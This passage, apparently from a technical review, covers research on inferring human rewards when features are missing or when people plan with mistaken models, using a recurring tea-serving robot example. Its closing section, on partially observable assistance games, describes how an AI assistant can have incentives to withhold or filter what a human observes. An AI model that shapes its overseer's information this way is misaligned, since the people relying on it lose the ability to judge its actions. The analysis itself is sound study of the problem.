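Haug and colleagues measure this danger by the teaching risk:

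ρ(A; w) = the largest value of w·v, over all v with Av = 0 and length at most 1.

The risk ρ lies between 0 and 1. If A simply drops some features, ρ is the length of the part of w that belongs to the dropped features. The woman's weights, scaled to length 1, are −0.32 and 0.95, and the robot lacks the second feature, so the risk is 0.95.

The definition gives a bound directly: the gap in true reward is at most ρ times the length of d. In the tea example the gap reaches this bound. If the learner matches the visible totals only to within ε, the gap is less than

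ε/σ(A) + ρ·D.

Here D is the greatest distance between the feature totals of any two policies, and σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A stretches a vector perpendicular to the invisible directions. Haug and colleagues prove this by splitting d into a visible part, whose length is at most ε/σ(A), and an invisible part, which can change the reward by at most ρ times its length.

### Better demonstrations or more features

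The teacher can reduce the damage from missing features by demonstrating suboptimal behaviour. Haug and colleagues show this with five cells in a row, whose rewards are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right. The agent starts in a random cell and must move one cell left or right at each step. The learner's only feature is whether the agent is in the middle cell. The reward there is 0, so this feature captures none of the reward weights w, and the teaching risk is 1.

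The best policy moves right and then alternates between cells 4 and 5. Its mirror image visits the middle cell just as often, so the learner may copy either. The table leaves out policies that choose at random.

| The teacher demonstrates | The learner may end up | Average reward per step in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating between cells 4 and 5 | there, or between cells 1 and 2 | 0.75 or −0.75 |
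| Alternating between cells 3 and 4 | there, or between cells 2 and 3 | 0.25 or −0.25 |

A teacher who wants to limit the worst case should demonstrate the second, mediocre policy. By the same reasoning, the woman's safest demonstration is to serve no tea, because a robot that copies her then won't serve tea in dirty cups.

Adding a feature works better. Suppose the teacher tells the learner when the agent is in cell 5. The best policy visits that cell more than any other policy does, so a learner that matches both features has to copy the best policy exactly. The teaching risk falls only to 0.77, but it bounds the worst-case loss, so the actual loss can be zero while the risk is still high.

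Haug and colleagues found the same pattern in 20 × 20 grids, where learners often did well at fairly high teaching risk, especially when rewards were only lightly discounted. With light discounting, a learner needs to know about only one distant source of reward. Their algorithm, TRGREEDY, adds whichever available feature lowers the teaching risk most, then lets the learner train again. With 70 randomly chosen features to teach from, it clearly beat adding features at random. It did slightly worse than a method that simulated the learner's training for every candidate feature, but that method takes far longer and requires the teacher to know how the learner learns.

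TRGREEDY still requires the teacher to know the true weights and the learner's worldview. The woman may not know which features her robot computes, so the robot may have to detect that it lacks features she cares about.

### Noticing that no available reward fits

Haug and colleagues also prove that, under a technical assumption about the achievable feature totals, if the teaching risk is above zero, the truly best policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. For example, if a woman leaves her hot tea because the cup is dirty, she appears to be giving up reward to a robot that can't see dirt. The usual model of noisy choice treats her action as a mistake. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) treats it as possible evidence that the robot's set of candidate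 rewards is wrong.

Their robot doesn't fix α, its confidence that the person chooses well. It keeps a joint belief over the weights w and α, and updates both after each demonstration:

new belief in (w, α) ∝ P(demonstration | w, α) × old belief in (w, α).

The probability of a demonstration is proportional to the exponential of α times its total reward. Since doubling w and halving α would give the same probabilities, the robot considers only weight vectors w of length 1. If some w explains the behaviour, the robot's belief concentrates on that w and a high α. If no w does, its belief spreads over all the weights at the lowest values of α. The robot can signal a problem when the most probable α is below a threshold for every w.

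To a robot whose features leave out cleanliness, a woman who abandons every hot drink in a dirty cup and no others seems to choose at random. Suppose the robot starts at even odds between α = 0.2 and α = 0, where α = 0 means random choice. If she abandons five of ten drinks at 80 °C, it ends about 99 per cent sure that α is 0. The robot should then suspect that its features are incomplete, although a careless woman would have produced the same result.

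Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that carries a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. When a computed demonstration kept the cup close to the table, the robot's belief favored the right weights and the highest α. A real person's clumsier demonstration also identified the right weights, with a somewhat lower α. When the demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, for which the robot had no feature, its belief favored the lowest α and was spread almost evenly over all the weights.

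A robot that a person pushes while it is moving has to judge faster. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues compare the push u with u*, the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount:

estimate of α = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is how much the person minds effort. A push of 10 units that achieves what 9 would have achieved gives a difference of 19. If 3 units would have been enough, the difference is 91 and the estimate is nearly five times lower. Somebody who pushes sideways is probably not trying to lower the cup. The robot then changes its weights in proportion to the probability that its features explain the push.

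In one example, a person pushes a robot to keep a mug upright, but the robot's only feature is distance from the table. With a fixed α, the robot changed the weight it gave to that distance, and its path began to oscillate. With an estimated α, it mostly ignored the pushes. This kept it from learning the wrong weight, but the mug still tipped.

The method can also fail to detect a missing feature. When the woman abandons 40 °C drinks in dirty cups, the reward for "hot" gives each choice a probability of a half whatever α is, so only the 80 °C drinks she abandons count against that reward. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues warn that this problem grows with the number of candidate rewards, because a large set usually contains one that fits any single input. The robot then needs many varied inputs to show that no candidate fits them all.

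### Teaching the robot a new feature

Once a robot knows that a feature is missing, it could ask for full demonstrations and learn a new reward from its raw sensor readings. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, ask for something more specific. In a feature trace, the person guides the robot from a state where the feature is strong to a state where it is weak. To teach "close to the laptop", she starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. The procedure has four steps:

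1. The robot estimates α from a correction. If the estimate is too low, it asks for traces.
2. A neural network learns a feature φ, with values from 0 to 1, that falls along each trace. The probability that state s ranks above s′ is exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))).
3. The robot adds φ to its list of features with a weight of 0.
4. It returns to the correction it could not explain, updates its weights and plans a new path.

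Traces are efficient because every pair of states in a trace provides a comparison. Ten traces of 39 states, the average length in the robot experiments, give 7,410 ordered pairs. The starts of the traces should have equal values, as should the ends, which adds 90 more pairs.

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, each with one feature missing. They compared it with maximum entropy IRL, which used the known features and demonstrations to learn a neural network reward. The reward learned from traces was closer to the true reward at every amount of data, although the demonstrations contained more states. They suggest that a demonstration has to convey both what matters and how to trade it off, while a trace conveys only what matters. Traces also cover states that a good demonstration would avoid.

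Twelve people with no experience of the method then gave ten traces per feature in a simulator. Their features were much closer to an expert's than to random ones. Rewards built on these features beat IRL, even though IRL had an expert's demonstrations on the physical robot. But the participants all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach. Someone correcting a robot at home would have to identify the missing feature herself, and Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues doubt that people would know how to teach one as abstract as comfort.

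*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to a robot that learns before it starts work. The person first teaches each feature separately, then demonstrates the task so the robot can learn how to combine the features.

A robot can learn a feature from a trace only if its readings contain that feature. If the woman leads the tea robot from a spotless cup to a filthy one, and it reads only temperature and location, its readings may be identical for every state on the trace, and no network can rank identical inputs. If the filthy cups also happen to be colder, the network will learn temperature and the robot will use it as a stand-in for dirt. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. Misleading correlations made it hard to train on positions and orientations together, so they gave the network one or the other, depending on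 the feature. If the readings don't contain the feature, the remedy is to install another sensor, as Haug and colleagues mention for cars and robots.

### What counts as a good representation

Bobu, Peng and colleagues offer a general definition of what all these repairs aim at. The definition scores how well the robot's map φ_R, applied to its observations o_R, matches the human's φ_H(o_H). Both take the history of observations, so φ_R could include a memory of the last wash. The alignment of the two maps is

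ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σ |Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)|² − λ·dim(φ_R),

summed over the situations they may meet. F is a matrix, dim(φ_R) is the number of dimensions in the robot's representation, and λ is a penalty for each one. The formula combines three criteria, and a fourth follows from them:

- The robot's representation should contain everything in the human's.
- It should contain little else, because irrelevant details invite false correlations.
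- The human's representation should be easy to recover from it, which is why F has to be linear.
- People should be able to understand it. If F is accurate, the robot can show a person its states translated into her features.

Suppose the woman's features are "hot" and "clean", each 0 or 1, and the robot has only "hot". The best F recovers "hot" exactly but leaves a total squared error of 1.5 for "clean" over the four combinations. With λ = 0.001, the score is −1.501. Adding "clean" raises it to −0.002. A camera image of 100 × 100 pixels might contain both features, but its 10,000 dimensions alone would lower the score to −10. Using temperature as a stand-in for "hot" also lowers the score, because no multiple of the temperature gives 0 at 20 °C and 40 °C and 1 at 60 °C and 80 °C.

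This is a stricter test than teaching risk. If the robot sees Aφ_H, recovering φ_H perfectly requires A to lose nothing, whereas the teaching risk is zero as long as A loses nothing that affects the reward. The difference may be small in practice, since φ_H by definition contains only what matters to the human. A bigger problem is that nobody can write down φ_H, so the formula is mainly useful for comparing approaches. Bobu, Peng and colleagues use it to review more than 100 papers.

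| Representation | What it may lack | Where the human effort goes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw observations | Nothing the sensors record | Thousands of demonstrations per task |
| List of features | Anything nobody listed or taught | Specifying and teaching features |
| Network trained without human labels | What matters to people, if training picked out other things | Designing useful training tasks |
| Network trained with human feedback | Less, if there is enough feedback | Giving the feedback |
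| Graph of objects and relations | Anything nobody included | Building and maintaining the graph |

Few of the papers measured alignment. In one comparison from these papers, learning features one at a time cut the error to a third of the error with raw observations, but noisy features did no better than raw observations. The effort of teaching a feature can therefore be wasted if the feature is taught badly.

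### Learning visual features from comparisons

Robots that work from camera images have far more inputs than the 27 position readings in the trace experiments. *What Matters to You?* avoids having to write down φ_H by asking only for comparisons. Two representations count as aligned if, for any three videos, they agree on which of the first two is more like the third.

In a method called RAPL, a person ranks three videos of a robot. RAPL then adjusts an image network so that the second-best video is closer to the best one than the worst video is. It measures the distance between two videos by matching their frames so that the total difference is as small as possible. A new frame gets a higher reward the more closely it matches the frames of a good demonstration. The human feedback is therefore used only to train the network's features, not a separate reward model.

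The 2023 experiments used a simulated person who ranked videos by a known reward. In one task, a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal, preferably together. With 150 rankings, the robot succeeded in about 70 per cent of trials using RAPL's reward, about the same as with the true reward. A network that learned a reward directly from the same rankings stayed at about 10 per cent or below, and doubling its rankings helped only a little. With 25 rankings, RAPL still reached about 45 per cent. RAPL also used ten expert demonstrations, so the comparison is not quite equal, but other image networks that used the same demonstrations without the rankings did no better than 10 per cent.

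*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested RAPL on real robots with real people. A robot learned to pick up a cup, a fork and a bag of chips from 100 demonstrations each, but often did so in ways the user disliked, such as gripping the inside of the cup. The user ranked 20 sets of videos for each task. RAPL learned a reward from these rankings and used it to generate 200 artificial rankings for retraining the robot. The table gives the share of 15 trials in which the user approved of the result.

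| Retraining | Cup | Fork | Bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Reward learned directly from 20 rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Reward learned directly from 60 rankings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| RAPL with 20 rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 100 human rankings, no learned reward | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

On average, RAPL did as well as the 100 human rankings with a fifth of the labels. This saves considerable time, since Tian and colleagues needed about a day to collect 200 rankings for one task. But with 15 trials per task, a difference of 0.1 is only one or two trials, so we can't tell from the table which of the two is better.

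### Do pretrained models already contain the missing features?

Large image models learn from millions of pictures, so they may already represent most of the features people care about. If so, the robot usually only has to select the right ones.

The simulations partly support this. RAPL started from ResNet-18, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, and trained only a new last layer that maps the network's 512 outputs to 32 numbers. This layer is a matrix much like the worldview A. The resulting reward worked as well as the true one, so the frozen part of the network must already have contained enough information about the objects and the goal.

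But the same network was useless as a basis for rewards before anyone selected features from it. The rank correlation between its reward and the true one was −0.09 (1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.59 after the 150 rankings. Two networks trained on videos of everyday activity scored 0.03 and −0.10. Selection meant setting 32 × 512 = 16,384 numbers, and the method that learned a reward directly failed to do this with the same network and the same rankings. In a harder version of the task, RAPL learned to attend to the objects' shape and ignore their colour, and succeeded in about 65 per cent of trials. Selection is therefore possible with modest feedback, but it is the main difficulty. Instructions in words may reduce the feedback needed.

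These tests also used preferences about things a camera can detect, such as whether objects move together or which part of a cup the gripper touches. Models larger than ResNet-18 will probably contain more of these features, but not any that the camera doesn't record. If a film of dirt on a cup is too thin to show in the picture, the clean cup and the dirty one give the network the same input, and no choice of last layer can separate them.

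## Inferring goals from people who plan with a wrong or simplified model

Even a robot that represents every feature the woman cares about can misjudge what she wants if it doesn't know what she expects her actions to do. Suppose she believes that covering tea with a saucer keeps it hot, but the tea cools by 20 °C a minute either way. Her tea is at 60 °C in a clean cup, and she is on a phone call that will last another minute. Finishing the call is worth 2 to her. She can cut the call short and serve the tea now, which is worth 10, or she can cover the tea, finish the call and then serve it.

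In her model, covering the tea is worth 12, because she gets the call and a hot drink. In the robot's model, the tea will be at 40 °C by the end of the call, so covering it is worth 2 if she wants hot tea and 12 if she likes tea at any temperature.

She covers the tea. With the robot's confidence α at 0.2, as before, this action has a probability of 0.17 if she wants hot tea and 0.60 if she doesn't mind the temperature. Starting from even odds, the robot assigns 78 per cent to "any temperature" after one such evening and 98 per cent after three. Her choice was sensible in her own model, but the robot evaluated it in a different model and took the difference as evidence that she doesn't mind lukewarm tea.

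### The person's dynamics as a second unknown

The robot can avoid this by treating the dynamics she plans with, T_H, as a second unknown next to her reward:

P(R, T_H | actions) ∝ P(R, T_H) × Π P(a | s, R, T_H), multiplied over the observed actions.

Each factor is the Boltzmann model of choice from before, except that Q looks ahead with T_H instead of the robot's own T. Ordinary IRL is the special case in which the prior gives all its probability to T_H = T. Here the robot needs only two candidates for T_H, which give these probabilities for covering the tea:

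| | She thinks the saucer works | She thinks it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| She wants hot tea | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| She likes tea at any temperature | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If all four combinations start out equally likely, three covered drinks raise the probability of "any temperature" to 66 per cent instead of 98. Further covered drinks cannot raise it above two thirds, because a woman who wants hot tea and trusts saucers would behave the same way as one who doesn't mind the temperature.

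To learn more, the robot needs to see a choice that doesn't involve saucers. Suppose she also abandons two uncovered drinks at 40 °C. The probability that she abandons each one is 0.5 if she wants hot tea and 0.12 if she doesn't mind. The robot now assigns a probability of 90 per cent to her wanting hot tea and 93 per cent to her believing in saucers.

### Early methods

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, learned the two unknowns one at a time. They first fitted T_H to a person's actions in tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer what she wanted in new tasks. They assumed that she acts almost optimally according to T_H, and that T_H stays the same from task to task.

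One task isn't enough to infer T_H, the person's model of how actions change the state, because any behavior would fit a T_H in which every action leads straight to the goal. Using several tasks with different goals rules this out. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting T_H to next states that some action could really produce, so that the person could be wrong about which action does what but not about what is possible. This helped when the person's model was close to the real one.

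They tested reward inference on simulated users in a grid world. Ordinary IRL failed to learn the rewards of users who planned with the wrong dynamics, while IRL with the fitted T_H learned them accurately. A method that estimated rewards and dynamics together did better than chance but much worse than theirs. Their algorithm can in principle learn the dynamics without known rewards, but they found that the correct dynamics were then usually too hard to identify.

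Twelve people then played *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The fitted dynamics ran more slowly than the real game, which matches the researchers' impression that players underestimated gravity. An assistant used the fitted model to infer where each player was trying to go and steered there under the real physics. Players crashed less and landed successfully more often. Their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. These results are only indirect evidence that the method found the players' real beliefs. The assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, and a slower craft is probably easier to land whatever the player believes.

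*Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) infers both the goals of a simulated animal and its model of the task. The animal looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and the colour of each box gives an unreliable hint about whether it contains any. The animal knows how the task works but has some of the numbers wrong. For example, it expects food to appear in the first box with a probability of 0.2 per step, but the true probability is 0.15. Pressing a button to open a box carries a penalty of 0.3 of a food reward.

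The algorithm searches for the rates and costs that make the animal's actions most likely, and also estimates its changing beliefs about the boxes. After 5,000 steps the estimates were close but not exact. The fitted animal expected food to be available more often than the simulated one did, but a higher estimated cost of pressing the button offset this, so the two behaved almost identically.

Wu and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to limited data. The discrepancy also shows how errors about beliefs and rewards can cancel out, since an optimist who dislikes pressing buttons may press them about as often as a pessimist who doesn't mind. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) extends the approach to continuous states and actions, and again recovers the internal model of a simulated agent.

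### Construals

The woman's belief about saucers is a mistake, but people also leave out things they know. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call the simplified version of a task that a person plans with a construal. They describe a task by a list of causes and effects, such as "walking into the couch stops you". A construal c is a selection from this list, and the person plans as if nothing else could happen. Its value is

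VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|.

Here π_c is the best plan in the simplified task, U(π_c) is that plan's utility in the real task, and |c| is the number of effects the person has to keep in mind. A good construal therefore includes only the effects that improve the plan by more than the effort of considering them.

Suppose the woman's cup is dirty and her tea is equally likely to be at 60 °C or 80 °C. If she remembers that tea cools while she washes the cup, she washes only at 80 °C. She then earns 9 at 80 °C and 0 at 60 °C, for an average of 4.5 without discounting. If she ignores cooling, she washes at both temperatures and earns 9 and −1, for an average of 4. Remembering earns her only 0.5 more, so if 1 is deducted for each effect she keeps in mind, she does better to ignore cooling. An observer who saw her wash a cup while her tea went cold might conclude that she enjoys washing up, when she had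 only ignored cooling to save mental effort.

To test whether people choose construals this way, Ho and colleagues had them steer a dot through mazes. In the first experiment, 161 people each solved 12 mazes with seven obstacles, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The ratings were higher for obstacles that the model included in a good construal. In another experiment, 78 people said which of two obstacles had been in the maze they had just solved, and the model predicted both their accuracy and their confidence. Some of these obstacles were far from the best route but important for planning it, so closeness to the route doesn't explain the result. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that all of this evidence about planning is indirect, because it comes from what people remember or report afterwards.

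In this version of the theory, a construal changes the dynamics but not the states, actions or reward, so an observer can keep the formula above and let T_H range over construals.

### Alice and the unlocked buildings

In their 2023 study of concept alignment, Rane and colleagues inferred goals from people who plan with a wrong or simplified model. In their example, Alice wants coffee and can go to a bakery or a fast-food restaurant. She strongly prefers the bakery, but it is in a closed courtyard that she can reach only by cutting through an unlocked building. She doesn't know that any of the buildings are unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows which buildings are unlocked would conclude that she prefers fast food.

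The simulations use mazes with a pink goal, a yellow goal and blue 3 × 3 blocks. Some blocks contain light blue squares, called notches, that a person can walk through. Each of the four demonstrators prefers either pink or yellow, and either understands notches or treats each block as solid. Each demonstrator walks through three mazes.

The difficult case is the demonstrator who prefers pink but doesn't understand notches. In one maze she can reach the pink goal without them, and she does. In the other two she can't, so she goes to the yellow goal. Rane and colleagues compared two observers:

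- The reward-only observer assumes that she plans with the true dynamics. It confidently inferred that she prefers yellow, because she went there more often.
- The joint observer also considers that she may not understand notches. It correctly inferred that she prefers pink.

The joint observer succeeds because one of its hypotheses fits all three paths. Someone who preferred yellow would have gone to the yellow goal in the first maze too. For the reward-only observer, at least one path has to be a mistake whichever goal she prefers, and she makes fewer mistakes if she prefers yellow. In the other three cases, the two observers did about equally well.

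Rane and colleagues also showed the paths to 100 people and asked whether each demonstrator preferred pink and whether she realised she could walk through notches. In the difficult case, 70 per cent identified the preferred goal, compared with 98 or 99 per cent in the other three. Most people therefore did better than the standard reward-only observer, which got the difficult case wrong.

The study shows that people can apply the joint observer's model, but it gives weaker evidence that they reason this way without prompting. Its instructions explained the model in plain words, telling participants that each person always goes to her preferred goal if she thinks she can reach it, and that a goal may seem out of reach to someone who isn't paying attention to notches.

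Rane and colleagues report a correlation with the human answers of 0.970 for the joint observer and 0.757 for the reward-only observer. The p-values, 0.029 and 0.242, are what correlations of that size give with four data points. There is only one data point for each demonstrator, so the comparison depends almost entirely on the difficult case.

The joint observer's task was also easy, because it only had to choose between two goals and two construals that the researchers had specified in advance. Rane and colleagues say that such a hard-coded model would clearly be insufficient in real settings, where a person might overlook any of countless features. They present the study as a demonstration of the problem and give examples of where it could matter. For instance, people who don't apply for financial support may not know that they are eligible, so an AI shouldn't assume that they aren't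 interested.

### What the performance bound covers

To show how much damage the wrong dynamics can do, Rane and colleagues borrow a bound from Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*:

difference in value ≤ γ · R_max · d / (1 − γ)².

R_max is the largest absolute reward. The distance d is the sum of the absolute differences between the next-state probabilities under the two sets of dynamics, taken at the state and action where that sum is largest. It ranges from 0 (identical dynamics) to 2 (no next state in common for some state and action).

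Rane and colleagues conclude that an observer with the wrong dynamics may drastically misjudge the reward, and Alice's case shows that they are right. Viano and colleagues consider a learner and an expert in different environments, such as someone learning to drive by watching the driver of a different car. They compare the policy the learner would get from an expert in its own environment with the policy it gets from the expert in the other one. Their bound limits the difference in true reward between these two policies when the learner uses them in its own environment. It doesn't limit how far the inferred reward is from the true one, which is what Rane and colleagues' conclusion is about.

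An error in the reward does not always cause a loss of value. If a robot learns from Alice and then walks the same streets for her, it goes to the fast-food restaurant as she does. It does exactly as well as she does, even though it is wrong about what she likes. The error does further harm when the robot orders coffee by delivery, with both places equally available, and picks fast food. The bound covers only the first situation.

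The theorem doesn't apply directly to Alice, because its expert also acts under different dynamics, while she walks through the real city and is wrong only in her planning. But a similar bound holds. A learner that reproduces her visits falls short of an ideal one by as much as she does by planning with the wrong model. The value of any fixed plan differs between her model and the real one by at most the expression above. Since her plan is the best one in her model, it can fall short of the truly best plan in the real city by at most twice that expression.

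Both papers call the bound tight, but the example that Viano and colleagues construct reaches only γ · R_max · d / (1 − γ), which is smaller than the bound by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the loss is 9d in the example, while the bound is 90d. Since the values of two policies can then differ by at most 20, the bound is informative only when d is below about 0.22. In the study's own example, d is 2 because Alice expects a wall to stop her and it wouldn't, so the bound is 180 and gives no information.

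Viano and colleagues also propose a learner for cases where the expert's dynamics are unknown. During training, an opponent takes control with a fixed probability and makes the worst possible move, which prepares the learner for a range of dynamics. In their experiments, the learner clearly beat standard IRL when the mismatch was large but sometimes did slightly worse when it was small.

### Inferring what a driver ignores

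Rane and colleagues gave their observer two construals to choose from. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, consider every selection of objects a driver might attend to, and try to infer her habits of attention. A driver from North Dakota may have learned to look out for ice, while one from southern California may tend to ignore it. In their model, the probability that a driver plans with a particular set of objects is proportional to

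exp(value of the construal + bias).

The construal's value follows the definition by Ho and colleagues. The bias adds a weight λ for each object of a given kind, so a driver with a negative λ for ice tends to leave ice out of her construal. The observer knows the driver's reward and looks for the weights that make her driving most likely, summing over all the construals she might have used.

The first test is a small grid. Reaching the goal earns 100, hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the drive, and hitting a traffic cone loses 10. Ice carries no penalty, but the car slips sideways on it with probability 0.4. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers, with weights between −50 and 50 for ice, cones and parked cars, and recorded 125 drives for each.

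The method recovered the weights for ice and cones well, but not those for parked cars. Overlooking a parked car can incur a penalty of 100, so the value of noticing it usually outweighs any bias within this range, and drivers with very different biases behave alike. Drivers' habits are therefore hardest to infer for the objects that are worst to overlook.

Banerjee and colleagues then asked whether ordinary IRL could explain an inattentive driver by giving her unusual rewards. They simulated 100 drives in which she had a moderate tendency to ignore ice. They gave IRL her true reward and let it add one bonus for driving on ice and another for driving on ice between cones, and adjust the discount factor and two kinds of random error. The best-fitting driver was noisier than the inattentive driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The inattentive driver drove over two icy patches about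 equally often, while the fitted driver used the first and mostly avoided the second. However, IRL could add only two bonuses, and a reward with a separate number for each square might have fitted better.

The last test used ten traffic scenes that Waymo, a self-driving car company, recorded on real roads. Computing a new plan for each construal would take too long, so Banerjee and colleagues used a pretrained driving policy included with their simulator and hid vehicles from it. Each construal contained only one other vehicle, and the weights concerned that vehicle's direction and movement. The method reliably recovered the weights of 215 simulated drivers from 80 drives each, about 12 minutes of driving per driver.

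The tests used real scenes with simulated drivers. The same model generated and interpreted the drives, so the tests show that the method works if people do choose construals in this way. Each simulated driver also kept one construal for a whole drive, whereas a real driver would start paying attention to a car that braked in front of her. Banerjee and colleagues call tests on human behaviour an important next step and suggest inferring rewards and biases together.

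### Can behaviour separate goals from planning?

Inferring a person's goals and her way of planning together raises a more basic problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward R and a planner p, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all her rationality, biases and false beliefs. An observer sees at most her policy π, so any pair with p(R) = π fits the observations. Every reward belongs to such a pair, because some planner produces π whatever the reward is. Observing her in more environments need not help, because the planner can account for whatever she does there.

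Three of these pairs are especially simple:

- She wants nothing, and her planner always outputs π.
- She gets a reward of 1 for each action that π prescribes and 0 for any other, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- Her rewards are the negatives of those, and she always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

One might hope to rule these out by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Their argument has two steps:

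1. Any pair that explains π also provides a way to compute π, by applying p to R. No pair can therefore be much simpler than π itself.
2. A short program can build each of the three pairs above from π. They are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be, while a realistic account of a person's biases and desires is likely to be more complex.

The same reasoning shows that reversing both the true reward and the true planner gives an explanation about as simple as the true one. In this explanation, the person wants the opposite of what she really wants and always plans as badly as possible. The argument is partly informal because program length depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could make the true pair the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore claim the result only for "reasonable" languages.

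The methods in this section avoid the worst of this by assuming that the person plans well in her own model, which rules out a planner that always picks the worst action. That isn't enough if T_H can be anything, because a strange enough belief can create the same ambiguity as an irrational planner. Suppose the woman washes every dirty cup before she serves tea. She may want clean cups and know that washing cleans them, or she may want dirty cups and believe that washing makes them dirty. Both explanations fit everything she does, and in both she plans perfectly.

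The observer therefore needs further assumptions about what she believes. Reddy and colleagues use tasks with known rewards. If the woman is washing cups for a guest who has asked for clean ones, the robot can learn what she thinks washing does. It must assume that she wants to please the guest and that she has the same beliefs when she makes her own tea. Ho and colleagues' theory provides another assumption, that people leave out real effects but don't invent false ones. Under this assumption, someone may forget that washing cleans a cup, but can't believe that it makes the cup dirty. This would also exclude her belief about saucers, so the assumption is too strict for people with false beliefs.

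Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and argue that no amount of observation could establish them. They also note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that people share many of these assumptions. An AI could be given these shared assumptions, but its inferences would then be only as good as people's shared judgements.

### Wrong models that still give the right answer

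Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate's 2023 paper *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies when an observer can use a wrong model of a person and still infer their goals well enough. For example, a wrong value of α is harmless because it only rescales the inferred rewards, so the observer still ranks every plan correctly.

A larger class of errors is harmless if the observer only needs to know which actions are best. Suppose the person's most likely action in every state is the best one for her, even though she doesn't follow the Boltzmann model. That model always gives the best action the highest probability, so an observer who fits it to her behaviour finds a reward under which her most likely actions are best. The best actions under the inferred reward are then the right ones in that environment, although the reward values may be wrong. Skalse and Abate find no comparable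 tolerance for errors about the dynamics or the discount factor.

When the woman groups her tea into "hot" and "not hot", the robot that scores her choices with its own dynamics gets her reward for washing wrong at both temperatures, but this leads it to the wrong action only at 60 °C. At 80 °C, washing first is her best action, and the robot still washes the cup even with its estimate of −5.5. At 60 °C, washing is a mistake that she makes because she doesn't expect the tea to go cold, and the robot makes the same mistake because of its estimate of 3.5.

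## When human and AI share a world but see different parts of it

The woman with the saucer was wrong about how tea cools, but a person can also misjudge a cup because she can't see it properly. Suppose the woman understands how tea cools but sits across the room, while the robot reads a thermometer in the cup. They agree about which states are possible and how one leads to another, but they receive different information about the current state.

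### Partially observable assistance games

Emmons and colleagues model this situation with a partially observable assistance game. It keeps every item of the ordinary assistance game and adds three:

- Ω_H, the set of signals the human can receive;
- Ω_AI, the set of signals the AI can receive;
- O(o_H, o_AI | s′, a_H, a_AI), the probability of each pair of signals, given the new state and both actions.

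Neither player sees the state directly, so each chooses actions based on its own past signals and actions. Because the signal distribution O depends on the AI's action, the AI can affect what the human sees.

An action interferes with observation if some other action has the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gives the human a more informative signal. Signal X is more informative than signal Y if someone could produce Y from X without knowing the state, but could not produce X from Y. Suppose the robot can display either "80 °C" or "hot", and the choice changes nothing else. Displaying "hot" interferes, because the human could work out "hot" from the temperature but not the temperature from "hot".

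Interference need not give her false beliefs. If she knows the game and the AI's policy, she can work out the correct probability of each state given her signals, even when the AI hides things. She is less certain than she could be but not misled, so Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception". They prove that an assistant with no goals of its own can still have three reasons to interfere.

### Making a noisy decision easier

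In one example, a person has to choose between two settings for a computer command. One setting is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, and all four cases are equally likely. The assistant can show her a manual that gives both values, or a summary that says only which setting is better. Showing the summary is interference because it gives her less information than the manual would.

Someone who always chose the better setting would earn 4 on average either way. Emmons and colleagues assume that she follows the Boltzmann model with α = 1:

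- With the manual, she chooses between 7 and 0 half the time and gets it right with probability 0.999. The other half of the time, she chooses between 1 and 0 and gets it right with probability 0.731. Her average is 3.862.
- With the summary, she always chooses between an expected 4 and 0. She gets it right with probability 0.982, and her average is 3.928.

The manual does worse than the summary because it shows her when little is at stake, and the Boltzmann model makes her careless in those cases. The summary is better only when α is above about 0.77. At 0.2, the value the tea robot has been using, she earns 3.08 with the manual and 2.76 with the summary.

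The incentive disappears if the human always chooses the best action. It also depends on whether people make more mistakes when less is at stake. Emmons and colleagues explain informally that a manual is more complicated and so easier to misread, but their calculation does not include the document's length.

### Passing on private information

An assistant may also hide something to tell the human what it knows. In another example, a person wants to install CUDA, software for running programs on Nvidia's graphics chips. She sees a list of the available versions but doesn't know which ones work with her other software. The assistant knows, but it can only remove versions from the list. If one of three versions works, a random choice succeeds a third of the time. If the assistant removes the two that don't, she always succeeds, even if she doesn't realise it removed anything.

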